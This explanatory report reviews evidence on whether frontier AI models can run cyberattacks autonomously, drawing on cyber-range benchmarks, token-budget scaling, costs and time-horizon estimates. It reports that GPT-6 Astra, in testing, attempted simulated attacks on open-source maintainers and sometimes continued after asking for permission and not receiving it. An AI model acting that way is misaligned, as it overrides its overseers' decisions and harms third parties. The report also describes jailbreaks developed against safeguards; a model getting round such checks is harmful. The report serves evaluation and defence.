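# Can current AI systems carry out cyberattacks on their own? The evidence, and how expert assessments changed within six months

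## What is an autonomous cyberattack?

A cyberattack is a deliberate attempt to enter, damage or disrupt a computer system without its owner's permission. Attackers have long used software for repetitive tasks, such as scanning a network or trying thousands of passwords, while a person read the results and decided what to do next. In an autonomous cyberattack, an AI system chooses the steps and carries them out, and a person at most sets the goal.

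The systems that raise this possibility are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series. Much of the worry is about scale. An attack that a person directs moves at that person's pace, and skilled attackers are scarce. An autonomous system could work continuously and against many targets at once, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). (The forum is an industry body; its members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.)

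### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe an attack as a sequence of stages, but they divide it differently. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on cyber threats, lists four stages in *Common cyber attacks* (2016): survey, delivery, breach and affect. The defence company Lockheed Martin's "Cyber Kill Chain" has seven. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, currently lists fifteen goals that attackers may pursue. The example of an invented company shows what these lists have in common.

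Suppose an attacker targets Marlow Seafood, a wholesaler with 200 staff, a website, some office laptops and a database of customers and their bank details. The attacker starts with a survey to learn who works there, what software the company runs and which of its systems anyone can reach from the internet. The attacker then gains first access, perhaps with a stolen password or through a program that nobody updated, to the laptop of a clerk in the accounts office. The laptop holds little of value, but if the attacker can keep access to it, it can serve as a foothold, a point inside the network from which to go further. The clerk's account has few permissions, so the attacker looks for wider privileges, ideally an administrator's. With those, the attacker can move from machine to machine as far as the database and pursue the objective there, such as copying the records or encrypting them and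 demanding a ransom.

An end-to-end attack covers all of these stages. Real attacks are less orderly than the list, because persistent attackers repeat stages and try to stay hidden throughout.

Little of the work in a cyberattack requires brilliance. The NCSC observed that attackers usually try freely available tools first. These work because so many organisations neglect basic security. The expensive alternative is a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, which in 2016 could sell for hundreds of thousands of pounds. Someone who wants Marlow's database probably does not need one. Whether a model can run an attack is therefore a separate question from whether it can find zero-days.

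### How a model comes to act

A language model takes in text and returns text. To act on a network, it needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. The model and scaffold together make an agent. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop used at Google DeepMind. A controlling program gives the model a task and instructions. The model replies with a command, and the program has the test environment execute it, then sends the output and the history so far back to the model. This repeats until the model solves the task or runs out of turns.

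Older attack software also ran many steps without a person. According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), that software followed a workflow written in advance, and people had to update its rules by hand, whereas an agent revises its actions as results come in. For example, a script written for one kind of login page stops if Marlow's is another kind, but an agent can read the page and try something else.

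How well a model does depends heavily on how long the loop may run. The DeepMind team allowed thirty commands per attempt. Later testers set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a fragment of a word). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of up to 100 million tokens, about as much text as several hundred novels. The scaffold condenses the earlier record so that the model can keep going. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before and after release. Its April 2026 report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found that this Anthropic model was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. A failure on a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do the task.

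Developers fit the models they release with safeguards: training to refuse harmful requests, filters, and monitoring of use. Testers often want to know the most a model could do, so they also measure it before these safeguards are added. A member of the public who types the same request may therefore be refused. However, models do not refuse every harmful request. In September 2026, SecurityWeek reported that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of "jailbreaks" (attempts to get a model past its safeguards) related to cyberattacks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% may still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

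### Degrees of autonomy

An attacker could rely on AI to very different degrees in the attack on Marlow. At the low end, the attacker asks a chatbot what an error message means. At the next level, the attacker gives the AI single tasks, such as writing a program to sort stolen files. Beyond that, an agent carries out most of the steps and stops occasionally for a person's approval. At the high end, the attacker states the goal in a sentence and the agent does the rest without human help.

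A campaign that Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42 analysed in July 2026 came close to that last description, or exceeded it. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the operator sent one instruction over the messaging app Telegram. When the agent judged its current targets unpromising, it surveyed other products and picked a new one.

Researchers study the low end of the scale with uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* draws on a trial in which 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, to show how access to AI affects what attackers with limited skills can do. The Frontier Model Forum found that AI companies' published safety frameworks typically set one threshold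 for substantial help to non-experts and another for end-to-end attacks without human intervention. The two concerns merge at the top of the scale, because an agent that needs only a goal requires hardly any skill from the person who sets it.

Researchers have tried to turn these gradations into numbered levels. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) collects scales that rank an agent by the tasks it performs, by its role towards the user, or by the user's role towards it. These scales can conflict, because an agent that does all the work but needs the user to approve every step could rank high on a scale based on tasks and low on one based on the user's role.

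The same problem occurs within cybersecurity. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) placed 39 of 47 attack systems at its highest level of autonomy. A few months earlier, the roboticist Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, had proposed a six-level scale adapted from self-driving cars and found no system that belonged at the top level. The two scales define that level differently. Most of the attack systems in the survey ran without human approval. Mayoral-Vilches reserves the top level for a system that handles every security task in all conditions, and argues that a system is not fully autonomous if a person can veto it at any point.

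### Same facts, different verdicts

Mayoral-Vilches applies the strict standard to XBOW, an AI tool that reached the top of a leaderboard for finding security flaws. Its makers called it "fully autonomous", but their staff reviewed its findings before submitting them, so Mayoral-Vilches counts people as part of the system. This standard is sensible for a company buying a security tool, which may cut back human supervision if it believes the advertising. It is less helpful to Marlow, because the reviewers were there to catch false alarms and comply with the leaderboard's rules, and a criminal could leave them out.

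The dispute over JADEPUFFER, a ransomware attack that the security firm Sysdig disclosed in July 2026, was about the human role in preparing it. According to Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026), Sysdig presented it as the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran end-to-end, with nobody directing individual steps "once the attack was underway". UC Today's *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered* reported Sysdig's later clarification that a person had chosen the victim, set up the infrastructure and supplied login details stolen earlier.

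Two experts can accept both accounts and still disagree about whether to call an attack autonomous. "Autonomous" is a fair description if the question is how fast an intrusion could spread through Marlow before anyone noticed, because the human preparation hardly affects that. The preparation matters a lot if the question is whether someone with no skills or contacts could have mounted the attack. JADEPUFFER does not meet the definition given at the outset, because a person did more than set the goal, although the technical execution of the intrusion would qualify. Knowing which stages the AI ran and what people provided is usually more informative than knowing the label.

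### Capability, propensity, use and impact

Suppose Marlow's owner reads that a new AI model is "dangerous". The word could mean that the model can carry out an attack (capability), that it tends to attack without anyone asking (propensity), that people are using it to attack (use), or that those attacks do harm (impact). Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, for instance, measure capability. The testers directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so its success is not evidence of what it would do unprompted. Measuring propensity requires different experiments. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes evaluations in which the model attempted simulated attacks on people who maintain widely shared software, and sometimes continued after asking for permission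 and not receiving it.

Capability and propensity can move in opposite directions. SecurityWeek reported that, according to OpenAI, Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks but was far less prone than its predecessor to bypassing safety restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a related distinction, stating that to escape human control, an AI system would need the capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.

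People can choose to use AI heavily in cyberattacks without having it carry out an entire attack. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks by the time Rodriguez and colleagues wrote in 2025. The examples they give are mostly routine, such as reading about published flaws, getting help with scripts and making fraudulent emails more persuasive.

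Harm depends on the attacker's capability and motivation and on the openings the victim leaves, the NCSC explained, and the victim controls only the openings. An attacker can also do harm without great competence. The JADEPUFFER agent wiped a live database and left a ransom note, but it had kept nothing to return if the victim paid, according to The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026).

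### Three kinds of test

Most of the evidence on capability comes from capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges and tests on real software.

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle, which the model solves by retrieving a hidden piece of text called the "flag". A program can check the answer, so testers can easily run hundreds of attempts. The Frontier Model Forum lists several drawbacks. The model is told exactly what to look for, whereas a real attacker often doesn't know. The model may also have seen published solutions during training. And developers use different scaffolds, which makes their scores hard to compare. Another problem is that the puzzles are becoming too easy for strong models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' offensive abilities, reports that Astra averaged 100% on isolated challenges in two categories, network attack and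 the exploitation of flaws. When models score this high, the test is saturated, meaning that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them.

Cyber ranges are simulated networks of many machines, in which the attacker has to chain many steps. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Such estimates are also used to calculate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it completes with a stated probability. Chaining is hard because even a small chance of failure at each step adds up. If a model got each of 32 steps right 95% of the time, independently and without retries, it would finish the whole chain in only 19% of attempts. At 99% per step, it would finish in 72%. Real agents can retry, but they also have to deal with the consequences of their earlier mistakes. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*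 reports that models commonly did well on individual tasks but failed to put them in sequence or to recover from errors they had caused.

AISI's ranges begin after the attacker has gained initial network access, so they don't test whether a model could break into Marlow in the first place. They have also lacked active defenders and any penalty for setting off an alarm. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now probably need live defenders because the models have become too capable for simpler settings. They concede that this costs far more and makes the results depend on the defenders' skill.

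Some tests use software that people actually run. In the easier version, the model is given a known flaw and has to write a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of it. In the harder version, the model has to find flaws itself. SecurityWeek reported that in one of OpenAI's tests, on recently disclosed flaws, Astra found two zero-days that it had not been given. This result is more convincing than a solved puzzle because nobody planted those flaws for a model to find. Still, an exploit is only one step in an attack, and someone has to get from there to the database. On OpenAI's own risk scale, a model can reach the "Critical" level through either zero-day exploits or novel end-to-end attacks on well-defended targets.

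### Google DeepMind's attack-chain argument

In 2025, when most of the evidence came from capture-the-flag exercises and quizzes, Rodriguez and colleagues objected that the scores did little to help defenders decide what to do. For example, knowing that a model is good at taking programs apart would not help Marlow decide whether to buy different software, train its staff, or do nothing. They proposed that testers look at the whole chain of an attack and ask which stages AI makes cheaper.

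They reasoned that some stages have always taken so much time or expertise that only skilled, well-funded groups could manage them, which has protected potential victims. On this view, the main danger is that AI could make one of those stages much quicker or easier. Suppose an attacker needs an hour to write a convincing email to Marlow's clerk, and a specialist needs forty to find a way from the laptop to the database. An AI that writes the email instantly saves one hour, while one that only halves the specialist's work saves twenty and may bring the attack within reach of people who could never have paid for it.

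To apply the idea, the team drew on the 12,000 recorded attempts to define seven typical attack patterns, then looked in each for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers struggle most. They judged each stage by how much time, effort and knowledge it takes and how easily an attacker can repeat it against many targets. Tests aimed at the bottlenecks would show how much easier a model makes those stages. The team compared the result to an inflation index, which tracks the price of a representative basket of goods.

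The first model the team tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 12 of 50 new challenges: both trivial ones, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 of medium difficulty and none of the 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and related skills, but about 6% of those on exploiting flaws. It mistyped commands, fell back on generic strategies and got stuck trying variants of the same idea. The team concluded that the model could not carry out an end-to-end attack, and that testers had focused on exploits and paid too little attention to how AI might help intruders stay hidden.

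The tests only partly matched the argument, because all 50 challenges were themselves capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of thirty commands. They covered every stage of an attack but didn't require the model to complete a whole one. The proposed cost index also needs weights for the different stages, which the paper didn't specify. But the question about cost has stayed relevant longer than the scores. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum recommended bottleneck assessments to developers deciding whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Scoring whole operations has also become more common. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* (2026) extends a method for rating single tasks to complete attack scenarios, on the grounds that many single-task tests are nearing saturation and models can now chain such tasks into full operations.

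## How far do models get in simulated networks with weak defences?

AISI's first two cyber ranges supply much of the public evidence on whether a model can carry out the stages of an attack in sequence. The larger one, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. The attacker starts inside the network without login details and has to find weak points, steal credentials, move between machines and reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Marlow's attacker would be at roughly this starting point after getting into the clerk's laptop. The smaller range, "Cooling Tower", is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment such as pumps and valves.

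AISI committed early to automated tests that needed no human graders, because it often has only a short time with a model before its release, according to the February 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. SpecterOps, a security company that sells ready-made ranges, helped AISI design and build its own, according to an acknowledgement from AISI in SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

The designers of such a range plant a chain of weaknesses, each of which opens the way to the next. A step is one link in that chain. The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones, from the first survey to full takeover of the network. A model solves the range if it completes every step in a single attempt before its tokens run out. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models jointly with AISI, and CAISI (2026) lists the "intentional attack path" among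 the differences between The Last Ones and a real network. A route through the range certainly exists, but Marlow's network may have none, or several that nobody planned.

Steps also differ greatly in how long they would take a human expert. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) reported that the best attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps, which they equated with about 6 of the 14 hours an expert would need for the whole range. The attempt therefore covered about two-thirds of the steps but less than half the work. An expert would average about 16 minutes on each of those 22 steps and about 48 on each of the remaining ten. AISI's later reports put the total at about 20 hours.

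### From two steps to full takeover

Folkerts and colleagues compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, the earliest, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while the latest, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. On Cooling Tower, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got beyond three.

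In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The model averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven failed ones must have averaged about 18. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on the same budget and never finished.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 attempts at the end of April. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) took this as a sign that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

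| Model | Token limit | Average steps (of 32) | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 100 million | about 22 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |

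With only ten attempts per model, small differences mean little. A model with a true success rate of 30% would finish two to four times in about 70% of such experiments, and six or more times in only about 5%. The gap between GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview could therefore easily be luck, and so could GPT-5.5's own improvement. The newer Mythos checkpoint was probably better than the old one, and its result on Cooling Tower supports this.

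A modest gain in reliability can produce a jump of this size. On the simple assumptions of the earlier calculation, a model has to get each step right 96.3% of the time to finish all 32 steps in 30% of attempts, and 98.4% of the time to finish them in 60%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they suggest why a model can look incapable of a long attack for a year and then complete one regularly a few months later, without suddenly getting better at individual steps.

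On Cooling Tower, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both failed in the ordinary IT part of the network, before they could do much to the industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not show that Mythos was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer Mythos checkpoint was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI pointed out that testers can miss a large gain in capability if they wait for a developer to announce a new model, since this gain came from a later version of a model they had already tested.

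The Last Ones went from unsolved to nearly saturated in little more than three months. By July, four publicly released models with private parameters had solved it, and the two most reliable finished 6 and 7 of 10 attempts, according to CAISI. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average. The Chinese model Kimi K3, which its developer had said anyone would be able to download, also finished once in ten attempts.

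### What a bigger token budget buys

Folkerts and colleagues also found that models completed more steps when given a larger token budget. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of steps, so going from 10 to 20 million tokens helped about as much as going from 50 to 100 million. Between 10 and 100 million tokens, progress increased by up to 59%, and it had not levelled off at 100 million.

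Opus 4.6 is an example of a gain of about this size. It averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens and about 16 at 100 million. With a budget of *B* million tokens, its progress was therefore roughly

steps ≈ 9.8 + 6.2 × log₁₀(*B* / 10),

which comes to a little under two extra steps per doubling.

More tokens help because an agent in a network can usually check its own work. It can see whether a stolen password opens the next machine and, if it has tokens left, try something else when the password fails. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that gains are largest where such feedback is available, as in coding, mathematics and cybersecurity. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

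Older models gained little from extra time because they lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from mistakes. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, found that models released from about November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed. On AISI's set of separate tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

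A low token limit affects the longest tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. By that rule, a 20-hour attack should take tens of millions, and no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. The results of 1.7 and 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens are therefore useful for comparing models, but no model could have finished the range with that budget.

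An attacker with money but little skill can get more out of an agent by letting it run for longer, which, as Folkerts and colleagues stress, takes no particular technical sophistication. To get more out of a human team, the attacker would have to recruit specialists and be able to judge their work.

However, the logarithmic relationship also limits how much further an attacker can get by spending more on tokens. If Opus 4.6 kept improving at the rate in the formula, it would need several hundred times the 100 million tokens to reach step 32 on average. This is a crude extrapolation, because later steps are longer and the rate may not hold. Mythos Preview finished three times with the same 100-million-token limit. An attacker stuck halfway through a network may therefore gain far more from switching to a better model than from spending more on the old one.

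That access is harder to buy. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Safeguards, which CAISI and AISI turned off for the American models in their joint July assessment, are another obstacle, though not a complete one. The Decoder reported that AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step ones. OpenAI then updated its protections, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Developing the jailbreak took expertise, so an unskilled attacker would probably have to get one from somebody else.

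### The cost of an attempt

A full run of 100 million tokens on AISI's ranges cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, but neither got as far as Opus 4.6.

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) gave a much higher figure of $12,500 for each Mythos attempt, or $125,000 for all ten. This works out at $125 per million tokens, which is Anthropic's price for text that Mythos writes. But most of the tokens an agent uses come from rereading the record of what it has already done, and developers charge far less for those. AISI's figure for Opus works out at only 85 cents per million tokens.

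The Decoder reported that Mythos could cost five times as much as an Opus model. If it used tokens in the same mix, an attempt would cost about $425. Attackers care about the cost per success, a measure proposed by Irregular that divides the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. This would be about $1,400 at 3 successes in 10, and about $700 at 6 in 10. An expert charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the 20 hours. These rough numbers put the model's price at or below the expert's, and an attacker can start a hundred agents at once much more easily than hire a hundred experts.

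AISI and Irregular found that on difficult tasks, the cost per success first falls as the token budget grows, because more attempts reach the end, and then rises again. It rises because the extra tokens mostly go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or is following a useless lead. An attacker would do better to abandon these attempts and start new ones.

*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* concluded from AISI's results that, to secure a system, defenders must spend more tokens finding its weaknesses than attackers will spend exploiting them. That may be right for unknown flaws in widely used software, where both sides are searching the same code. The Last Ones is weak evidence for the claim, because nobody was defending the network and its designers had planted the weaknesses. Marlow can also make attackers' searches much more expensive by installing updates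 and improving access controls, without outspending them on AI.

### What a solved range leaves open

AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks on its own once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

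The missing penalty affects both the success rates and the finding about token budgets. Extra tokens help partly because they let the agent retry after failing, and in The Last Ones a failed attempt costs only money. On a monitored network, any wrong password or clumsy scan could alert a defender. An agent that needs 100 million tokens of trial and error could be locked out long before it has used them. The steady gains from larger budgets may therefore be considerably smaller on a monitored network.

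AISI acknowledged that its step counts alone don't show why a model failed. A model that stops at step 18 may lack the skill for step 19, or it may have lost track of a long operation. The difference matters for forecasts, because better general planning could fix the second problem without any new training in hacking.

Still, many organisations neglect basic security, so plenty of real networks are as poorly defended as the one in the test. The range's lack of defences is little reassurance to those organisations. Its small size and planted route may matter more, and two academic groups have built tests that are relevant to both.

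### Networks with harmless machines

If every machine in a test has a flaw, the agent never has to work out which ones are worth attacking. The makers of PACEbench, a set of tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory used in its February 2026 risk report, call this a "presumption of guilt". As described by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, PACEbench has 32 environments of four kinds:

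- 17 have a single machine with one known flaw.
- 7 have several machines, in most cases with harmless ones among them.
- 5 require the agent to break into one machine in order to reach the next.
- 3 put a firewall for web applications in front of the flaw.

The agent gets five attempts at each environment, and one success is enough. The four categories count for 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of a total score between 0 and 1.

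Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.280. Sonnet's score fell from 0.59 on single machines to 0.37 on groups of machines and 0.13 on chains. No model finished the hardest chain, which combined three flaws across two connected networks. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro broke into the first machine but got no further, partly because they failed to use what they had found there.

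The report contradicts itself about the firewalls. According to the text, no model got past any of them, but the results table gives Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 each a score of 0.333 in that category, equivalent to one success in three, and their totals include it. If the text is right, Sonnet 4.5's total should be about 0.27.

Dongrui Liu and colleagues concluded that the strategic reasoning needed for a complex network was beyond AI's "current grasp". Two months later, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step chain. Liu's team could not have included Mythos because they tested only models available by the end of January. They also stopped each agent after 150 actions, or 80 in the simplest environments. Given what AISI found about budgets, that limit may have caused some of the failures, although the report doesn't show how many.

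*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on larger networks in June. The benchmark, built at Fudan University, has two parts. In the first, the agent receives the address of a web application and has to find and exploit as many flaws as it can. The 15 real applications contain 110 flaws: 18 zero-days, 56 that were already public and 36 that the researchers added. The second part consists of eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, of which 113 are decoys. The agent gets only an entry address and, unlike in AISI's ranges, first has to break into the machine at that address.

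GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, came first in both parts. It exploited 16.1% of the web flaws on average and completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 14.6% of the flaws and completed 15.0% of the tasks, not counting 12 attempts in which it refused to continue. The best agents took over almost all of some networks but never got past the entry point in others. Results also varied a lot between attempts. In one network, GPT-5.5 failed to break into a vulnerable service with a standard hacking tool, but on another attempt it wrote its own exploit and got in.

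The 16.1% is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is the share of all flaws that the agent found, and an attacker may need only one to get in. Over three attempts, GPT-5.5 found 31 flaws across 12 of the 15 applications. Not every flaw would give an intruder a foothold, so it could not necessarily have broken into 12 companies. But the number of applications with at least one exploitable flaw is more useful to a company than the percentage.

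GPT-5.5 had averaged about 22 of 32 steps (69%) on The Last Ones, so 31.7% looks like a steep fall, but several things changed at once. Most machines were decoys, the agent had to get in by itself, and it was limited to 500 actions and two hours. The Fudan researchers also scored the agent differently, by checking for a marker that it had to leave on each captured machine. Nobody has yet tested these changes separately, so we can't tell from the fall how much the planted route in AISI's range had helped.

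Fengyu Liu and colleagues tested how much hints helped the agents. A map of the internal network made little difference to several of them. Giving GPT-5.5 details of the weaknesses raised its score inside the networks from 31.7% to 46.3%. Finding the weaknesses was therefore a substantial part of the problem, but GPT-5.5 still failed at more than half of the tasks even when told what the weaknesses were.

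Their analysis suggests that the agents failed partly because they wasted time on machines that had nothing to exploit, where an experienced intruder would have moved on. In another case, they broke into a company's internal wiki but did not search it systematically for passwords, so they missed the rest of the route. PentestGPT-V2, an agent built specifically for such work, failed at the same place, so a more specialised scaffold was not enough.

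Some of the Fudan networks also had defences, including antivirus software, decoy services that record anyone who touches them, and in a few cases a simulated defender that reacted to suspicious behaviour. When antivirus software deleted an agent's malicious file, the agent could often alter the file and quickly regain access. But the agents also repeatedly set off the decoy services and triggered warnings in the logs, which would have given an attentive defender several chances to stop them.

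## How fast is the ability growing, and how is the rate measured?

The Last Ones is useful for ranking models, but it is a single attack, and measuring the rate of progress requires many tasks of different lengths. For this AISI uses its "narrow cyber suite", a collection of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness, for example in a web application. AISI calculates each model's time horizon from the results. It leaves its cyber ranges out of the calculation because it had only two in May 2026.

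The method comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that applies it mainly to software engineering.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

First, evaluators time skilled people attempting each task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If two experts need one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. The model then attempts each task (six times at METR), and a program scores the results.

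Next, the testers fit a curve that relates the model's success to the length of the task. The usual formula, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give it, is

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *p* is the probability that the model solves a task that takes a person *t* minutes, and the logarithm on the left is the natural one. α reflects the model's ability, and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses a chosen probability. For 80%, where the odds of success are 4 to 1, this gives

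*t*₈₀ = 2^((α − ln 4) / β).

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If β were 1, a value chosen only for illustration, the same curve would give the model a 97% chance of success on four-minute tasks, a 50% chance on tasks of about 42 minutes and an 18% chance on two-hour tasks.

The 16 minutes measure a task's difficulty, not how long the model works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 80% also doesn't mean that the model has an 80% chance of completing each task of that length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all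 ended the same way, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

This matters for estimating how much an attacker gains by retrying. If every failure were due to chance, a second attempt would raise an 80% success rate to 96%. In practice a retry will usually help less, because some tasks are beyond the model's ability.

Unlike METR, AISI uses only cybersecurity tasks. Its headline figure is the 80% horizon, while METR publishes both the 50% and 80% horizons. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of its 228 tasks. AISI gives every model the same simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task, while METR chooses a scaffold to suit the model and checks whether the model had enough tokens.

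Another of METR's caveats is that the people it times don't know the task's background, so they probably take longer than professionals working on a system they know. This is less of a problem for cybersecurity, because someone breaking into Marlow Seafood would usually be new to the network too.

### From a horizon to a doubling time

To measure the rate, testers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it is

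*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*m* / *d*).

Starting from Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes, a doubling time of 8 months gives a horizon of about 27 minutes after six months and 45 minutes after a year. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives about 39 and 94 minutes. The two rates are hard to tell apart over a few months, especially when measurements are uncertain, but after a year the faster rate gives a horizon about twice as long.

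Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential growth on its chart is an empirical finding rather than an assumption of the method. METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola to models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. But a good fit to past data doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue, and AISI says its own curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

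### Three estimates in six months

In November 2025 AISI estimated that both the 50% and the 80% horizon were doubling every 8 months. The two rates might agree because β in the formula is about the same for every model. The 80% horizon would then be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both would grow at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on METR's data, a single β for all models generally predicted results better than a separate β for each.

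By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). AISI described this as an acceleration. That may be right, but both estimates rest on only a few models, especially the earlier one, so a few new results can change them a lot.

AISI reported in May that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above both trends. If Sonnet 4.5 was typical of the best models when it came out in September 2025, a doubling time of 4.7 months would have put the 80% horizon at around 50 minutes by May. The suite has six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. Even if Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat behind its rivals, that could not explain such a large gap.

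AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The models were released within weeks of each other, so their results show that ability rose but not how fast it will grow afterwards.

### Other measurements of the rate

METR's first set of tasks, published in March 2025, showed software horizons doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. AISI recalculated the rate from METR's more recent data, using the 80% horizon and starting in late 2024 to match its own estimate. It found a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

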